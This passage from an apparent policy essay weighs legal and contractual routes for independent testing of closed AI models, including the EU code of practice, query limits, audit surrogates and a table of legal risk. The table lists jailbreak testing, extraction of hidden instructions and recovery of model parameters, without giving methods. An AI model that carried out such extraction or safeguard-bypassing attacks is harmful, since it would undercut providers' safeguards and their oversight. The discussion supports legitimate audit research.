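The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies sign voluntarily, does more for outside researchers. Its safety chapter commits signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models, including the models' reasoning where it is available. Signatories may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This comes close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted, but only for evaluators the company has accepted. The commitment covers testing and publication and doesn't expressly allow anyone to train a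 model on the results.

| Route | Who chooses the evaluator | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Company access programme | The company | Usually the researcher, within the programme's rules |
| Paid or invited testing | The company | Depends on the contract |
| Voluntary agreement with a government institute | The government, if the company takes part | The institute, within the agreement |
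| EU code of practice | The company, using criteria it publishes | The evaluator, after any permitted delay |
| Evaluation under the AI Act | The Commission | The Commission, within confidentiality rules |
| Testing without permission | The researcher | The researcher |

The last route gives the researcher the most freedom but the least protection. It also produces some of the most useful checks, because the company can't prepare for them or choose a sympathetic examiner.

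### Research as a cover for copying

Any promise to leave researchers alone also gives copiers a reason to pose as researchers. This worry is reasonable, because fraudsters have exploited Anthropic's educational accounts and security research programmes. Outsiders can't judge the size of the problem, since the company hasn't said how many of the fraudulent accounts used them.

Checking researchers' identities would help, and Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let universities and non-profit organisations authorise their own researchers. Each organisation would have its own API keys, so the company could trace misuse and hold the organisation responsible. The University of Michigan has already acted as the intermediary for independent research on Meta's social media data. However, companies might accept only friendly partners. The arrangement also does little for people like Southen,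 who found a real problem without institutional support, so it should only supplement an appeals process.

A limit on queries would also separate most audits from most copying. With 10,000 prompts, a tester can measure a failure rate to within about one percentage point, whereas DeepSeek used 800,000 samples to train other models on R1's outputs. The limit would have to apply to a whole institution, since 80 projects with 10,000 prompts each would reach the same total.

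Query limits can't stop every useful copy. Gudibande and colleagues taught a student model one narrow skill with only 6,000 examples. That is encouraging for an auditor who wants a surrogate for a single subject, but a competitor could copy the skill with just as few examples.

For that reason, what happens to the trained model matters as much as the number of queries. A team can publish its findings and methods but keep the surrogate's weights on its own machines and delete them at the end. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025), a former lawyer for the Allen Institute for AI, supports a safe harbour only for genuine non-commercial research that meets strict criteria, and warns that anyone can use an openly released model for any purpose. If a university released its surrogate, a company could build a product on it without querying the original.

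Withholding the weights makes the research harder to check, but a second approved team could do some checking by examining the surrogate on the first team's computers. Providers could put these conditions into a short standard permission that names the team, limits the number of prompts, bars release or commercial use of the surrogate, and sets a deletion date. Honest auditors could work under most of these terms, which would offer little to anyone copying a model to make a product. The provider should not be able to veto the findings.

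### What a researcher may do

The table below describes the law as it stood in early December 2026 and is not legal advice. Except in the last row, it assumes someone is querying a closed model through an honestly opened account. "Unsettled" means no court has clearly decided the point. The table omits the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act because it has not become law.

| Activity | Usual contract position | United States | European Union | Does permission change it? |
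|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing ordinary test results | Allowed, though scripted use of a consumer chat account may not be | Lawful | Lawful | Rarely needed, but may prevent a mistaken ban |
| Testing jailbreaks | Forbidden unless a safe harbour applies | Low risk under the CFAA; section 1201 probably doesn't apply; some outputs are illegal to generate | **Unsettled** whether API customers have a right to study the model that overrides the ban | Yes, but it can't make illegal content legal |
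| Drawing out hidden instructions | Usually forbidden | **Unsettled** under trade secret law; the Copyright Office and NTIA disagree about section 1201 | **Unsettled**; depends largely on whether the contract's ban is valid | Yes, it removes most of the risk |
| Recovering a model's parameters | Forbidden as reverse engineering | Reverse engineering is a proper way to learn a trade secret; **unsettled** whether breaking a contract changes that | **Unsettled**, for the same reason as hidden instructions | Yes, as with the 2024 attack on OpenAI's models |
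| Training a private surrogate for an audit | Unclear; it may not "compete", but OpenAI's business terms forbid "model extraction" | Mainly a contract question; enforcement **unsettled** | **Unsettled**, though the purpose of studying the model helps the auditor | Yes, if it expressly covers training |
| Releasing a student trained on the answers | Usually forbidden if the student competes; DeepSeek allows it for R1 | Copyright in the answers is unlikely; contract and trade secret claims **unsettled** | Copyright in the original program gives little protection; validity of the contract's ban **unsettled** | Yes, within the terms of the licence |
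| Doing any of these with a false identity or after a ban | Forbidden | Substantial to high risk under the CFAA; **unsettled** for distillation | The right to study a program probably doesn't apply | Only if the provider knowingly agrees to the access |
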